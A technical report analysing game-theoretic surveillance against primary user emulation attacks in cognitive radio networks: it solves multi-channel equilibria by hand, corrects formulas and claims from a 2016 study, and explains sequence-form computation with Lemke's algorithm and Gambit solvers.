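$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{\min(M,N)}\binom{N}{i},$$

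where the 1 stands for staying out. With ten channels and a limit of three, there are 176.

The sensor then reports each channel as allowed or disallowed, so there are $2^N$ possible results. (An alarm, from here on, means a disallowed reading, whatever caused it.) The manager sees the whole result before it acts. If $d$ channels show an alarm, it can check any set of up to $L$ of them, which gives it

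$$\sum_{j=0}^{\min(L,d)}\binom{d}{j}$$

options, including checking nothing. When $L=1$ this is simply $d+1$.

The smallest interesting case has two channels, one possible attack and one possible check. In its game tree, the attacker moves first and can stay out, attack channel 1 or attack channel 2. Chance then produces one of four sensing results, so the manager can be at any of twelve nodes. The manager knows the result but not the attacker's move, so the nodes form four information sets of three nodes each. The manager has three options if both channels show an alarm, two if only one does, and one (do nothing) if neither does. The tree therefore has 24 end points. The licensed users need no branches because the probabilities $p_N$, $p_A$ and $\rho_A$ already average over their activity.

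A complete plan for the manager specifies one option for every result. One such plan is to check channel 1 if it alone shows an alarm, check channel 2 if both do, and otherwise do nothing. There are $3\times2\times2\times1=12$ such plans, so the full payoff table has 3 rows and 12 columns.

The table grows very fast. For $M=L=1$, Ta and colleagues give the number of plans as

$$\prod_{k=1}^{N}(k+1)^{\binom{N}{k}},$$

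which is 864 for three channels and 14,929,920 for four. Their formula for general $M$ and $L$ contains a slip, since it gives 2 plans instead of 12 for the two-channel case. It counts only the largest sets that the manager could check, and it limits their size by $M$ where it should use $L$. The correct count multiplies the number of options above over all $2^N$ results.

A behaviour strategy is much shorter, needing four probabilities for two channels and 32 for four channels. The manager loses nothing by using one, because they move only once in a frame and have no earlier moves to remember. Finding an equilibrium without writing out the big table is a separate problem, which the hand calculation below avoids.

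Security staff who receive more computer alerts than they can investigate have the same shortage of checks. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) describes several earlier games about them. In one, the defender fixes an order of priority before seeing how many alerts arrive, and investigates all the higher-priority alerts before any lower ones. A second model relaxes this by giving each type of alert a budget, still fixed in advance, and a third assumes that both sides know the number of false alerts beforehand. The radio manager has more freedom because it can respond to the whole pattern of alarms. In the example below, its response to an alarm on channel 1 depends on the reading on channel 2, which no fixed order of priority can express.

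### Building the expected payoff

Each channel $t$ has the payoffs in the single-channel table, with its own probability $\rho_A^t$ in place of $\rho_A$. A player gets nothing from a channel that it leaves alone.

Let $A$ be the set of channels under attack, $r$ the sensing result and $D$ the set of channels that the manager checks. The attacker's total payoff $U_A(A,r,D)$ is the sum of its payoffs over the channels in $A$, and the manager's total payoff $U_D(A,r,D)$ is the sum of its payoffs over the channels in $D$. Adding payoffs this way assumes that attacking two channels costs exactly twice as much as attacking one. An attacker whose main expense was equipment could attack a second channel cheaply, so it would tend to attack channels in pairs.

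The third step weights each total by $p(r\mid A)$, the chance of the sensing result $r$ given the attack $A$. If the licensed users and the sensor's errors are independent from channel to channel, this chance is a product with one factor per channel. If channel $t$ is under attack, its factor is $p_A^t$ when it reads disallowed and $1-p_A^t$ when it reads allowed. If it is not under attack, the corresponding factors are $p_N^t$ and $1-p_N^t$.

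Finally, weight by what the players do. If the attacker chooses the set $A$ with probability $\alpha(A)$ and the manager responds to the result $r$ by checking the set $D$ with probability $\delta(D\mid r)$, then

$$\Omega_A=\sum_{A}\alpha(A)\sum_{r}p(r\mid A)\sum_{D}\delta(D\mid r)\,U_A(A,r,D),$$

and the manager's expected payoff $\Omega_D$ is the same expression with $U_D$ in place of $U_A$.

The sums must include the empty sets, "no attack" and "no surveillance", but in the formulas that Ta and colleagues print, both sums start at 1 and leave them out. Omitting "no surveillance" does not change the manager's payoff, which is 0 when it does not check. The omission is serious for the attacker, whose aim is to attack a channel that goes unchecked. If the attacker always attacks channel 1 of the worked example and the manager never checks, the attacker's true expected payoff is $0.72-0.2=0.52$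 per frame, but the printed formula gives 0. Omitting "no attack" does not change the attacker's payoff, but it leaves out the cost of every check that the manager makes in a frame without an attack.

These are almost certainly slips in the notation, not the computation. The paper's later matrix version of the game lists both missing actions, and its plotted results behave as the corrected formula predicts.

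### Two channels solved by hand

Ta and colleagues plot the equilibrium for two channels whose licensed users are active in 20% and 50% of frames, with $M=L=1$. They don't show the calculation, but it can be done by hand for two channels. The other parameters are the same as in the single-channel example, with $P_d=0.9$, $P_f=0.1$, $C_A=0.2$, $G_A=1$, $P=2$, $C_S=0.1$ and $G_S=1$. Without an attack, channel 1 shows an alarm with probability 0.26 and channel 2 with probability 0.5. Under attack, either channel shows an alarm with probability 0.9. When it does, the probability that the channel is actually free is 0.8 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2.

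Multiplying these gives the chance of each sensing result.

| Attacker's action | Both alarm | Only channel 1 | Only channel 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13% | 13% | 37% | 37% |
| Attack channel 1 | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Attack channel 2 | 23.4% | 2.6% | 66.6% | 7.4% |

Suppose that the manager never checks when both channels show an alarm. (This is a guess, to be tested afterwards.) Let $x_1$ be the probability that it checks channel 1 when that channel alone shows an alarm, and $x_2$ the same for channel 2. Having a free channel is worth 1 to the attacker if nobody checks and $-2$ if the manager does, so on average it is worth $1-3x$. The attacker is indifferent between staying out and attacking channel 1 when

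$$0.8\,\big[0.45+0.45(1-3x_1)\big]=0.2,$$

which gives $x_1=0.52/1.08\approx48.1\%$. For channel 2 the condition is

$$0.5\,\big[0.234+0.666(1-3x_2)\big]=0.2,$$

so $x_2=0.25/0.999\approx25.0\%$.

The manager's two conditions give the attack rates. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities of an attack on each channel, and $a_0=1-a_1-a_2$ the probability of none. Checking a lone alarm on channel 1 breaks even when the expected gain from a catch equals the cost of the check:

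$$0.8\times0.45\,a_1=0.1\,(0.45a_1+0.026a_2+0.13a_0).$$

For a lone alarm on channel 2,

$$0.5\times0.666\,a_2=0.1\,(0.05a_1+0.666a_2+0.37a_0).$$

Replacing $a_0$ by $1-a_1-a_2$ turns these into two linear equations,

$$0.328a_1+0.0104a_2=0.013,\qquad 0.032a_1+0.3034a_2=0.037,$$

with the solution $a_1\approx3.6\%$, $a_2\approx11.8\%$ and $a_0\approx84.6\%$.

We first check the attacker's payoffs. An attacker who targets channel 1 gains 0.36 on average from frames in which both channels show an alarm and the manager checks neither, but loses 0.16 from frames with a lone alarm, because the manager checks nearly half of them. The total of 0.20 is just enough to offset the effort of attacking. An attacker who targets channel 2 gains 0.117 from the first kind of frame and 0.083 from the second, again 0.20 in all. To check the manager's payoffs, we need the number of attacks behind each kind of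 alarm. The expected numbers in 10,000 frames are as follows.

| | Both alarm | Only channel 1 | Only channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,100 | 1,100 | 3,130 |
| Attack on channel 1 | 161 | 161 | 18 |
| Attack on channel 2 | 277 | 31 | 787 |
| All frames | 1,538 | 1,292 | 3,935 |
| Chance of an attack on channel 1 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of an attack on channel 2 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 20.0% |

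A check on channel 1 breaks even at an attack probability of $0.1/0.8=12.5\%$, and a check on channel 2 at $0.1/0.5=20\%$. When only one channel shows an alarm, the attack probability on that channel equals its threshold, so the manager is willing to randomise. When both channels show an alarm, both probabilities are below their thresholds. A check would then lose 0.016 on average on channel 1 and 0.010 on channel 2, so the manager does best to check neither, as guessed.

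The attacker attacks channel 2, the worse channel, more than three times as often as the better one. Channel 2 is busy half the time, so most alarms on it don't come from attacks, and the manager can catch an attack only when the channel is free. Attacks there must therefore be more frequent to make checking worthwhile for the manager.

### Why two alarms justify less checking than one

An attack somewhere is more likely when both channels show an alarm (28.5%) than when only channel 1 does (14.9%) or only channel 2 does (20.5%). But a check examines only one channel, so its value depends on the chance of an attack on that channel.

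The first two columns of the table have the same number of attacks on channel 1 (161) and the same number of frames with no attack (1,100). They differ only in the number of attacks on channel 2, which is 277 in the first column and 31 in the second. A reading of allowed on channel 2 almost rules out an attack there, since an attack would probably have set off the alarm. An alarm on channel 2 leaves that possibility open, and because this attacker can hit only one channel, channel 1's alarm is false in every frame where channel 2 is attacked. The same argument works with the channels exchanged.

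Each of the two checks loses money by itself, so the manager would make neither even without the limit of one check.

The small difference between 12.5% and 10.5% moves the manager from checking half the alarms to checking none because the manager's choice has a sharp threshold. The attacker's indifference fixes only the average chance of a check. On channel 1, an attacker must face a 24.1% chance of a check whenever its attack sets off the alarm, as in the single-channel game. Half of its alarms come with an alarm on channel 2. The manager doesn't check those, so it must check the other half at twice the rate, or 48.1%. On channel 2, 74% of the attacker's alarms are lone ones, and the manager checks 25.0% of them, which gives the single-channel figure of $0.74\times25.0\% = 18.5\%$.

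This also shows why no other equilibrium is possible with these numbers. If checking channel 1 after a double alarm were worthwhile, checking it after a lone alarm would be even more worthwhile. The manager would then check every lone alarm, and an attack on channel 1 would lose money, so the checks would find nothing. The attacker can't ignore one of the channels either, because the manager would stop watching it.

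Real channels are often not independent. A burst of interference may set off the sensors on both channels, or one licensed user may occupy both at once. Either would add double alarms without an attack, which would strengthen the case for leaving double alarms alone.

### What happens as a catch becomes more valuable

Ta and colleagues vary network demand (the ratio of capture gain to penalty) and find three regions. At low demand, the manager never monitors and the attacker always attacks the better channel. At medium demand, the manager monitors the better channel and attacks shift towards the worse one. At high demand, the manager monitors both. The manager's monitoring rates are constant within each region.

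The hand calculation reproduces this pattern. With the penalty at 2, the first region lasts until the capture gain $G_S$ reaches 0.125. Below that, checking channel 1 is not worthwhile for the manager even if an attack there is certain, because the channel is free only 80% of the time. The attacker attacks channel 1 in every frame and earns 0.52.

When the capture gain is between 0.125 and about 0.201, the manager checks 25% of the lone alarms on channel 1. This lowers the value of attacking channel 1 to 0.25, the same as for channel 2, which nobody watches. The attacker still attacks in every frame. At a capture gain of 0.15, 22% of the attacks go to channel 1 and 78% to channel 2.

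The attacker stays out of some frames only when the capture gain $G_S$ is above 0.201. Above that threshold, the manager uses the rates of 48.1% and 25.0% regardless of the gain, and a higher gain only reduces the frequency of attacks. The attacker stays out of 26% of frames at $G_S=0.25$ and 84.6% at $G_S=1$.

The paper also reports that the third region widens as the penalty rises. This follows from the choice of axis. Raising the penalty from 2 to 10 leaves the boundary at a capture gain of 0.201, but the ratio of gain to penalty at that boundary falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

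Ta and colleagues conclude that equilibrium monitoring "significantly mitigates" the attacks. They support this by comparing the manager's expected payoff with its payoff under two simpler rules. Under one, which they call uniform surveillance, the manager monitors all disallowed channels uniformly. With a limit of one check, that presumably means checking one randomly chosen alarm in every frame that has any.

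In the worked example, if the attacker keeps to its equilibrium strategy, the manager's advantage over this rule is only about 2 per 1,000 frames, on a payoff scale where a catch earns 1. All of that advantage comes from not wasting checks on double alarms. If the attacker responds to the rule, it never attacks, and the manager loses 63 per 1,000 frames by making about 630 useless checks. In equilibrium, the manager makes about 161 checks, catches 16 attackers, breaks even, and suffers about 63 successful attacks. The equilibrium therefore gives the manager a higher payoff despite many more attacks. Since that payoff doesn't include losses from successful attacks, comparing payoffs can't establish that the network is better protected.

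### Whether the game splits into single-channel games

Ta and colleagues claim that whenever $L$ is at least $N$, the multi-channel game is equivalent to several separate single-channel games, which the formulas for one channel would solve, and that its equilibrium is unique. They sketch a proof, arguing that a manager with enough checks for every alarm can treat each channel separately and that each single-channel game has a unique equilibrium, a result they take from *Surveillance Strategies Against Primary User Emulation Attack in Cognitive Radio Networks*.

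The sketch accounts only for the manager's limit and never mentions $M$. If $L$ is raised to 2 in the two-channel example while $M$ stays at 1, the claim should apply. But as shown above, a second check makes no difference, because neither check is worthwhile after a double alarm. The equilibrium is therefore unchanged, and it is not the combination of the single-channel equilibria.

| | Single-channel games combined | Equilibrium with $M=1$, $L=2$ |
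|---|---|---|
| Attack on channel 1 | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Attack on channel 2 | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| Check on channel 1, lone alarm | 24.1% | 48.1% |
| Check on channel 2, lone alarm | 18.5% | 25.0% |
| Check on channel 1, double alarm | 24.1% | 0% |
| Check on channel 2, double alarm | 18.5% | 0% |

The attack rates are close, but the manager behaves quite differently. The left-hand column cannot be a second equilibrium, because against an attacker who used its attack rates and never hit both channels, the manager would gain about 2.5 per 1,000 frames by checking every lone alarm and no double alarms.

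The left-hand column requires the attacker to decide independently whether to attack each of the two channels, which would produce attacks on both in the same frame about 5 times in 1,000. An attacker limited to one channel can't do that. Its attacks on the two channels are mutually exclusive, so an alarm on one is evidence about the other. The same problem arises for any number of channels if $M$ is below $N$ and the attacker sometimes attacks each channel, because $N$ independent decisions would occasionally produce attacks on all $N$ at once.

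The claim holds up better when $M=2$. If the attacker decides about each channel independently, at the single-channel rates, the reading on one channel gives no information about the other, and the manager is indifferent about whether to check any alarm. If the manager checks each alarm at its single-channel rate, the attacker is also indifferent about each channel, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

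It is not the only one, however, because infinitely many other sets of rates also work. For example, the manager could check channel 1 after 34.1% of double alarms and 14.1% of lone alarms, and channel 2 after 3.7% of double alarms and 23.7% of lone alarms. An attack on either channel alone then faces the same average rate of checking as before. If the attacker attacks both, the manager checks channel 1 more often and channel 2 less often, and the two changes cancel.

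Having multiple equilibria of this kind causes few problems. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that equilibria are interchangeable in their security games, where the attacker picks one target and nobody has a sensor: if each player uses a strategy from some equilibrium, the two strategies together form an equilibrium. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of those games, but the defender's can vary. In their two-target example, the defender gets 1 or 2/3, depending on which equilibrium strategy the attacker uses. In the family of radio equilibria just described, only the manager's strategy varies, so the manager can choose any member of the family and both players' expected payoffs remain zero.

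The condition that $L$ be at least $N$ is stricter than necessary. Suppose that $M=2$ but the manager has only one check. After a double alarm, the manager can check channel 1 with probability 24.1%, channel 2 with probability 18.5%, and neither with probability 57.4%. Each channel is then checked at its single-channel rate, so the combined equilibrium still holds. The manager only needs the sum of the single-channel rates over all channels to be at most $L$. With five channels like channel 1, the sum would be about 120%, and one check per frame would not be enough.

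So the corrected claim requires that the attacker be able to attack every channel at once and that the manager have enough checks to cover the sum of the single-channel rates.

### Why the sensor makes combinations matter

The failure for $M<N$ is a little surprising, because limits on the number of attacks cause no such trouble in a large class of security games. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, study games in which the attacker hits a fixed number of targets, the defender covers a fixed number, and payoffs add up over the targets hit. They show that both players' expected payoffs depend only on the probability of attack and the probability of defence at each target. It does not matter whether the attacker hits targets 1 and 2 together or always separately, as long as the probability of attack at each target stays the same. They also note that a defender who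 has chosen a probability of defence for each target can always find a mixed strategy that produces those probabilities.

As in *Additive Security Games*, the payoffs in the radio game add up over channels. The defender in that paper chooses its targets without seeing anything first, but the radio manager chooses after a reading of every channel and uses everything it knows about how attacks combine to interpret that reading. Only the average rate of checking against each possible attack still matters to the attacker, which is why the single-channel figures of 24.1% and 18.5% reappear in the two-channel solution.

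In practice the manager has to guess $M$, because it depends on the attacker's equipment. Suppose the manager guesses too low, assuming that the attacker can hit only one channel, and so ignores double alarms. An attacker with two transmitters can then attack both channels at once, which sets off both alarms 81% of the time. Its expected payoff is about 0.63 per frame, more than the 0.52 it could get by attacking channel 1 alone with no manager.

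Checking each alarm at its single-channel rate, regardless of the other channel, holds either kind of attacker to an expected payoff of zero. Against the equilibrium strategy of an attacker limited to one channel, this rule reduces the manager's payoff by about 0.9 per 1,000 frames, as much as nine checks would. That loss seems worth accepting unless the manager has good reason to think that the attacker has only one transmitter.

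## Computing the equilibrium when there are many channels

The two-channel solution began with a guess about which alarms the manager would ignore. With four channels there are 16 possible sensing results, so a guess is much less likely to be right. A computer can search for the solution instead, but only if the description of the game is small enough.

### Why complete plans multiply

Take four channels, one possible attack and one possible check. One sensing result has no alarm, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four, and the manager always has one more option than there are alarms. Multiplying the options over all 16 results gives the number of complete plans:

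$$1\times2^4\times3^6\times4^4\times5 = 14{,}929{,}920.$$

The attacker has five actions, so the full table has about 75 million cells with two payoffs in each, which a modern computer could just about store. With five channels, the manager has about $3.7\times10^{16}$ plans, and no computer could store the table.

Most of that table is repetitive. For example, two plans that differ only in their response to four simultaneous alarms have almost the same payoffs, because four alarms at once are rare. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, attributes such growth in table size to "parallel" information sets, which a player reaches after making the same earlier moves. They typically arise when a player learns something about an opponent's move, as the manager does from a sensor.

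If we list the manager's options result by result, without combining them into plans, the numbers add instead of multiplying: $1+8+18+16+5=48$.

### Sequences and realization plans

The sequence form describes the whole game using such a list. Von Stengel (1996) proposed it in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* as a replacement for the table of plans. The Russian mathematician Romanovskii had published the central idea in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades.

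A sequence is the list of moves that one player makes on the way to some point in the game tree. The empty sequence, written $\varnothing$, belongs to a player who has not moved yet. A realization plan gives each sequence a weight equal to the probability that the player makes all the moves in it, provided that chance and the opponent make the moves needed to reach each of those decisions.

Suppose a manager measures a suspicious channel again 40% of the time and, after doing so, checks it 30% of the time. The sequence "measure, check" has weight $0.4\times0.3=0.12$, and "measure, don't check" has weight 0.28. These add up to 0.4, the weight of "measure". We can recover the behaviour from the weights by division, since $0.12/0.4$ is 30%. This works only with perfect recall, because each information set must have a single sequence leading to it.

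Weights keep the arithmetic linear. With behaviour probabilities, the expected payoff contains products of the manager's unknown probabilities, such as $0.4\times0.3$ here. The sequence form treats each product as a single unknown. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, lists the drawbacks of the alternatives: distributions over plans are exponentially large, and behaviour strategies make expected payoffs nonconvex and so hard to optimise.

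In the radio game each player moves only once per frame, so no sequence has more than one move and the weights are simply behaviour probabilities. For two channels, let $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the attacker's weights on staying out, attacking channel 1 and attacking channel 2. For the manager, let the superscript list the channels that show an alarm and the subscript give the channel checked, with 0 for no check. The constraints are

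$$a_\varnothing=1,\qquad a_0+a_1+a_2=a_\varnothing$$

for the attacker, and

$$\begin{aligned}
y_\varnothing&=1, & y^{12}_0+y^{12}_1+y^{12}_2&=y_\varnothing,\\
y^{1}_0+y^{1}_1&=y_\varnothing, & y^{2}_0+y^{2}_2&=y_\varnothing, \qquad y^{\text{none}}_0=y_\varnothing
\end{aligned}$$

for the manager, with no weight below zero. In matrix form these are $Ea=e$ and $Fy=f$, where

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\-1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
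F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\-1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0&0\\-1&0&0&0&1&1&0&0&0\\-1&0&0&0&0&0&1&1&0\\-1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and $e$ and $f$ consist of a 1 followed by zeros. Each row after the first belongs to one information set.

### Where chance goes

The probabilities of chance moves are fixed, so we include them in the payoff matrix. The entry for a pair of sequences is the payoff at the end point they lead to, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the way there. If a pair leads to several end points, the entry is the sum of these products, and if it leads to none, the entry is zero.

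The following table does this for the two-channel example of the previous section, with the manager's payoff first in each cell.

| Channels with an alarm | Manager's move | No attack | Attack on channel 1 | Attack on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No check | 0; 0 | 0; 0.270 | 0; 0.070 |
| Both | Check 1 | −0.013; 0 | 0.315; −0.810 | −0.023; 0.070 |
| Both | Check 2 | −0.013; 0 | −0.045; 0.270 | 0.094; −0.281 |
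| Only 1 | No check | 0; 0 | 0; 0.270 | 0; −0.005 |
| Only 1 | Check 1 | −0.013; 0 | 0.315; −0.810 | −0.003; −0.005 |
| Only 2 | No check | 0; 0 | 0; −0.010 | 0; 0.200 |
| Only 2 | Check 2 | −0.037; 0 | −0.005; −0.010 | 0.266; −0.799 |
| Neither | No check | 0; 0 | 0; −0.010 | 0; −0.015 |

For example, an attack on channel 1 sets off both alarms 45% of the time. When both go off, checking channel 1 earns the manager $0.8-0.1=0.7$ on average, which becomes $0.45\times0.7=0.315$ when weighted by the probability of both alarms. If the manager never checks, an attack on channel 1 earns the attacker $0.270+0.270-0.010-0.010=0.52$, the figure found earlier.

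We add an empty sequence for each player, with all its entries set to zero. Each player's payoffs then form a 4-by-9 matrix, $A$ for the attacker and $B$ for the manager, with the attacker's sequences as rows.

### The equilibrium as a complementarity problem

The attacker's best response to a fixed $y$ maximises $a^{\mathsf T}Ay$ subject to $Ea=e$ and $a\ge0$. This is a linear programme, since both the objective and the constraints are linear. Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with one variable for each constraint of the first. The dual variables $u$ measure how much the attacker can earn from each information set onwards. The manager has the same kind of variables, $v$, one for each sensing result and one for the start.

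These variables give every sequence a shortfall, the amount by which it falls short of the best the player could do:

$$g=E^{\mathsf T}u-Ay\ge0,\qquad h=F^{\mathsf T}v-B^{\mathsf T}a\ge0.$$

In equilibrium nobody uses an inferior move, so for every sequence either its weight or its shortfall is zero:

$$a^{\mathsf T}g=0,\qquad y^{\mathsf T}h=0.$$

These conditions and the constraints on $a$ and $y$ form a linear complementarity problem. In the two-channel equilibrium, after a double alarm, checking channel 1 has a shortfall of about 0.0025 per frame and checking channel 2 has a shortfall of about 0.0016, so both weights must be zero. Checking a lone alarm has no shortfall, so its weight can be positive.

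Everything here is linear except the either-or conditions, and those are the hard part. Leaving out the empty sequences, two channels have 11 such conditions, which could be met in $2^{11}=2{,}048$ ways. Four channels have 53, and about nine quadrillion ways. (In a zero-sum game, such as the contest over second measurements, the problem reduces to a single linear programme, which is much easier.)

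### Lemke's algorithm

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in 1996 that an algorithm by Carlton Lemke solves this problem without trying all the combinations. It adds one artificial variable, $z$, which makes an initial solution easy to find, and then steps from one solution to a neighbouring one until $z$ is zero. Each step, called a pivot, raises one variable until another reaches zero. The partner of the variable that reached zero rises next. For example, if the shortfall of a player's move reaches zero, the weight on that move can then grow.

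The 1996 version needed a very technical proof that the algorithm terminates. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2000) gives a version that is easier to interpret. In it, $z$ is the weight on an arbitrary starting guess about how both players behave, and the players put the rest on best responses.

The two-by-two game from the start of the report is small enough to follow by hand. The manager wants to monitor when the probability of attack is above 10%, and the attacker wants to attack when the probability of surveillance is below 26.7%. We start by guessing that both probabilities are 50%.

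1. At $z=1$ both players follow the guess. Against it, the attacker does better to stay out and the manager does better to look. As $z$ falls, attacks become rarer and surveillance more frequent. At $z=0.2$ the probability of attack reaches 10%, the probability of surveillance is 90%, and the manager is indifferent.
2. Now $z$ stays at 0.2 while the manager looks less often. When surveillance has fallen to 26.7%, the attacker is indifferent too.
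3. The attacker begins to choose some attacks of its own. These replace the attacks in the starting guess as $z$ falls to zero, so the total stays at 10%.

The path ends at the equilibrium of 10% and 26.7%. If the starting guess gives every plan a positive probability, this equilibrium is also normal-form perfect, which means it is robust to certain small mistakes by the players.

The algorithm stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. If a game has infinitely many equilibria, as the two-channel game does when the attacker can hit both channels, a different starting guess may lead to a different equilibrium. Von Stengel also warns that researchers have constructed games on which related pivoting methods take exponentially many steps, though such games do not seem typical.

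### How the 2016 study builds its matrices

Ta and colleagues use this method but treat the sensing results as part of the attacker's sequences, which they call a trick. For four channels, the attacker then has 86 sequences: the empty sequence, five actions, and $5\times16=80$ combinations of an action and a result. The manager has 48 moves. Ta and colleagues report an 86-by-48 matrix, which includes the attacker's empty sequence but not the manager's.

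The paper's constraints require only that the weights on an action's 16 results add up to the weight on the action. Read literally, they let the attacker choose the sensor's reading. To prevent this, the constraints would have to fix each result's share of the weight at its actual probability. The paper also multiplies the payoffs by that probability, and this step would then have to be removed because the weights would already include it.

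The literal version is a different game. In the two-channel example, it has an equilibrium in which the attacker never attacks and always picks the reading with no alarms. The manager threatens to check either channel at least 25% of the time if it shows an alarm, but never has to do so because no alarm comes. Real sensors raise false alarms, so the manager would have to carry out the threat, which would be expensive.

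Ta and colleagues probably did not solve this literal version. They used Gambit, a software package that accepts chance moves directly, and their plots show the same pattern as the hand calculation for two channels.

The standard form works without any special technique. Because the attacker is blind, it has a single information set. With four channels, it has six sequences: the empty one, staying out, and one attack per channel. The manager has 49 sequences, so the matrix is 6 by 49 and has 294 entries, compared with 4,128 in the published version.

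| Channels | Complete plans | Run time with plans | 2016 sequence matrix | Run time with sequences | Standard sequence matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 s | 16 × 8 | 2 s | 4 × 9 |
| 3 | 864 | 1,960.7 s | 37 × 20 | 32.4 s | 5 × 21 |
| 4 | 14,929,920 | no result | 86 × 48 | 11,564 s | 6 × 49 |
| 5 | about $3.7\times10^{16}$ | no result | 199 × 112 | about 12 hours | 7 × 113 |

Ta and colleagues measured the run times on a laptop. The matrix sizes other than 86 by 48 follow from the counting rules above.

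With three channels, the sequence form is 60 times as fast, and with more than three it is the only method that finishes. Von Stengel and colleagues also found in experiments that only the sequence form was tractable for larger games.

The absolute run times are less informative about the method. The run time rises 357-fold from three channels to four but less than fourfold from four to five, although the matrix grows by a similar factor both times. One pivot on the four-channel problem updates a few tens of thousands of numbers, which takes a laptop about a millisecond or less in ordinary arithmetic, so three hours would be enough for millions of pivots. Much of the time may therefore have been spent on something else, such as calculating with exact fractions, and a better implementation could probably handle more channels.

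### Growth that the sequence form does not remove

The size of the sequence form is proportional to the size of the game tree, which more than doubles with each added channel. With ten channels the manager has 6,144 moves, which is manageable and far fewer than the number of plans, which has 780 digits. With 20 channels the manager has 11.5 million moves.

The equilibrium is easier to compute when the channels are alike, because the manager then needs to know only how many alarms there are. Suppose that all four channels are like channel 1 of the example, with the licensed user active 20% of the time. The attacker is indifferent when the manager checks 24.1% of the alarms set off by attacks. Such an alarm is the only one in the frame 40.5% of the time ($0.74^3$). So the manager can ignore every frame with two or more alarms and check a lone alarm with probability $24.1/40.5$, or 59%. The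 manager is indifferent about checking a lone alarm if the attacker attacks in 14.4% of frames, spread evenly over the channels. At that rate, any check after two or more alarms would lower the manager's expected payoff, so these strategies solve the game.

Ta, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2018) report in *Strategic Surveillance Against Primary User Emulation Attacks in Cognitive Radio Networks* that if the manager instead commits to a policy in advance, finding the manager's best policy takes less computation than finding a Nash equilibrium.

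### What current solvers add

Gambit is still under active development, and the Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) lists ten solvers. The lcp solver handles two-player game trees using the sequence form and Lemke's algorithm, and lp solves constant-sum games by linear programming. The enumpoly solver searches for all equilibria by going through the sets of actions that might have positive probability, which takes a long time when the manager has 48 moves. The logit solver follows a path of "quantal response" equilibria, in which players make mistakes, but less often when the mistakes would lower their payoffs more. These equilibria may describe a human attacker better than exact indifference does.

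In July 2026 Gambit gained the ability to import games from OpenSpiel, another software library, and in September a new path-following solver.

Two past errors listed in the release notes on the Gambit Project's *Install* page are also a reason to check the output. In January 2026 the developers fixed an error that had made the sequence-form solvers return wrong answers for games with payoffs attached before the end of the tree. The radio game has this form if the cost of an attack is attached to the attack itself, which is a natural way to draw it. Two years earlier they fixed the lp solver, which could return strategies that were not an equilibrium if the game had chance moves anywhere but at the root. The radio game has such moves, because the sensor's errors come after the attacker's move.

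Verifying a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. For the radio game, it requires computing the expected payoff of each attack and, for each sensing result, the expected payoff of each check, as in the hand calculation.

Ta and colleagues represent all attackers as one player, but several attackers who do not coordinate would have to be separate players. Newer research deals with games of more than two players. With three players, expected payoffs contain products of two opponents' probabilities, so finding an equilibrium is no longer a linear complementarity problem. Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, starts from an artificial game that is easy to solve and follows a smooth curve of solutions as that game changes into the real one.

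Hou tested two versions on random games. In one family of three-player games, both versions solved every game with 193 variables and two actions per information set, in a median time of two to three minutes. With 385 variables, they failed on 25% and 15% of the games, respectively, and took a median of about 17 minutes. A radio game with two separate attackers and six channels would have about 340 variables by the same count, but it is structured quite differently from the random games.

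Other recent methods compute stricter kinds of equilibrium. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) covers perfect equilibria for any number of players, and *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026) covers proper equilibria, which are stricter still. These refinements help rule out empty threats, like the one in the literal version of the 2016 constraints. They matter less in the standard radio game, because an imperfect sensor occasionally produces each possible reading, so the manager has to carry out whatever it planned for it.

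### The numerical study and its comparison rules

Ta and colleagues computed two-channel equilibria for penalties of 0.4, 2 and 10 times the gain from using a channel, and each time found the three regions of network demand described earlier. With the lowest penalty, the manager starts to monitor both channels at a network demand of about 0.5, which again corresponds to a capture gain of about 0.201.

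Besides uniform surveillance, they compared the equilibrium strategy with a random rule, under which the manager picks at random among all its possible actions. The equilibrium strategy gave the manager a higher expected payoff in many cases and never a lower one. If the attacker keeps to its own equilibrium strategy, the random rule cannot do better, because the manager's equilibrium strategy is by definition a best response to the attacker's. In the two-channel example with a penalty of 2 and a capture gain of 1, the manager's payoff is only 1.3 per 1,000 frames lower under the random rule than under the equilibrium strategy.

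An attacker who knew that the manager was following the random rule would stay away, as with uniform surveillance. The manager would then make about 337 useless checks per 1,000 frames and lose 34, whereas in equilibrium it breaks even but suffers 63 successful attacks. If each successful attack causes the network more than about 0.53 in harm beyond what the payoffs include, the random rule is better for the network, provided that the manager can commit to it.

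### Testing the advice to set a high penalty

In the single-channel game, a high penalty reduced attacks only where it also raised the capture gain. The next table shows the same test for two channels. On the left, the capture gain is half the penalty, so network demand stays at 0.5. On the right, the capture gain stays at 1.

| Penalty | Gain tied to penalty: frames with an attack | Successful attacks per 1,000 frames | Gain fixed at 1: frames with an attack | Successful attacks per 1,000 frames |
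|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 457 | 16.1% | 47 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 63 | 15.4% | 63 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 14 | 15.4% | 75 |

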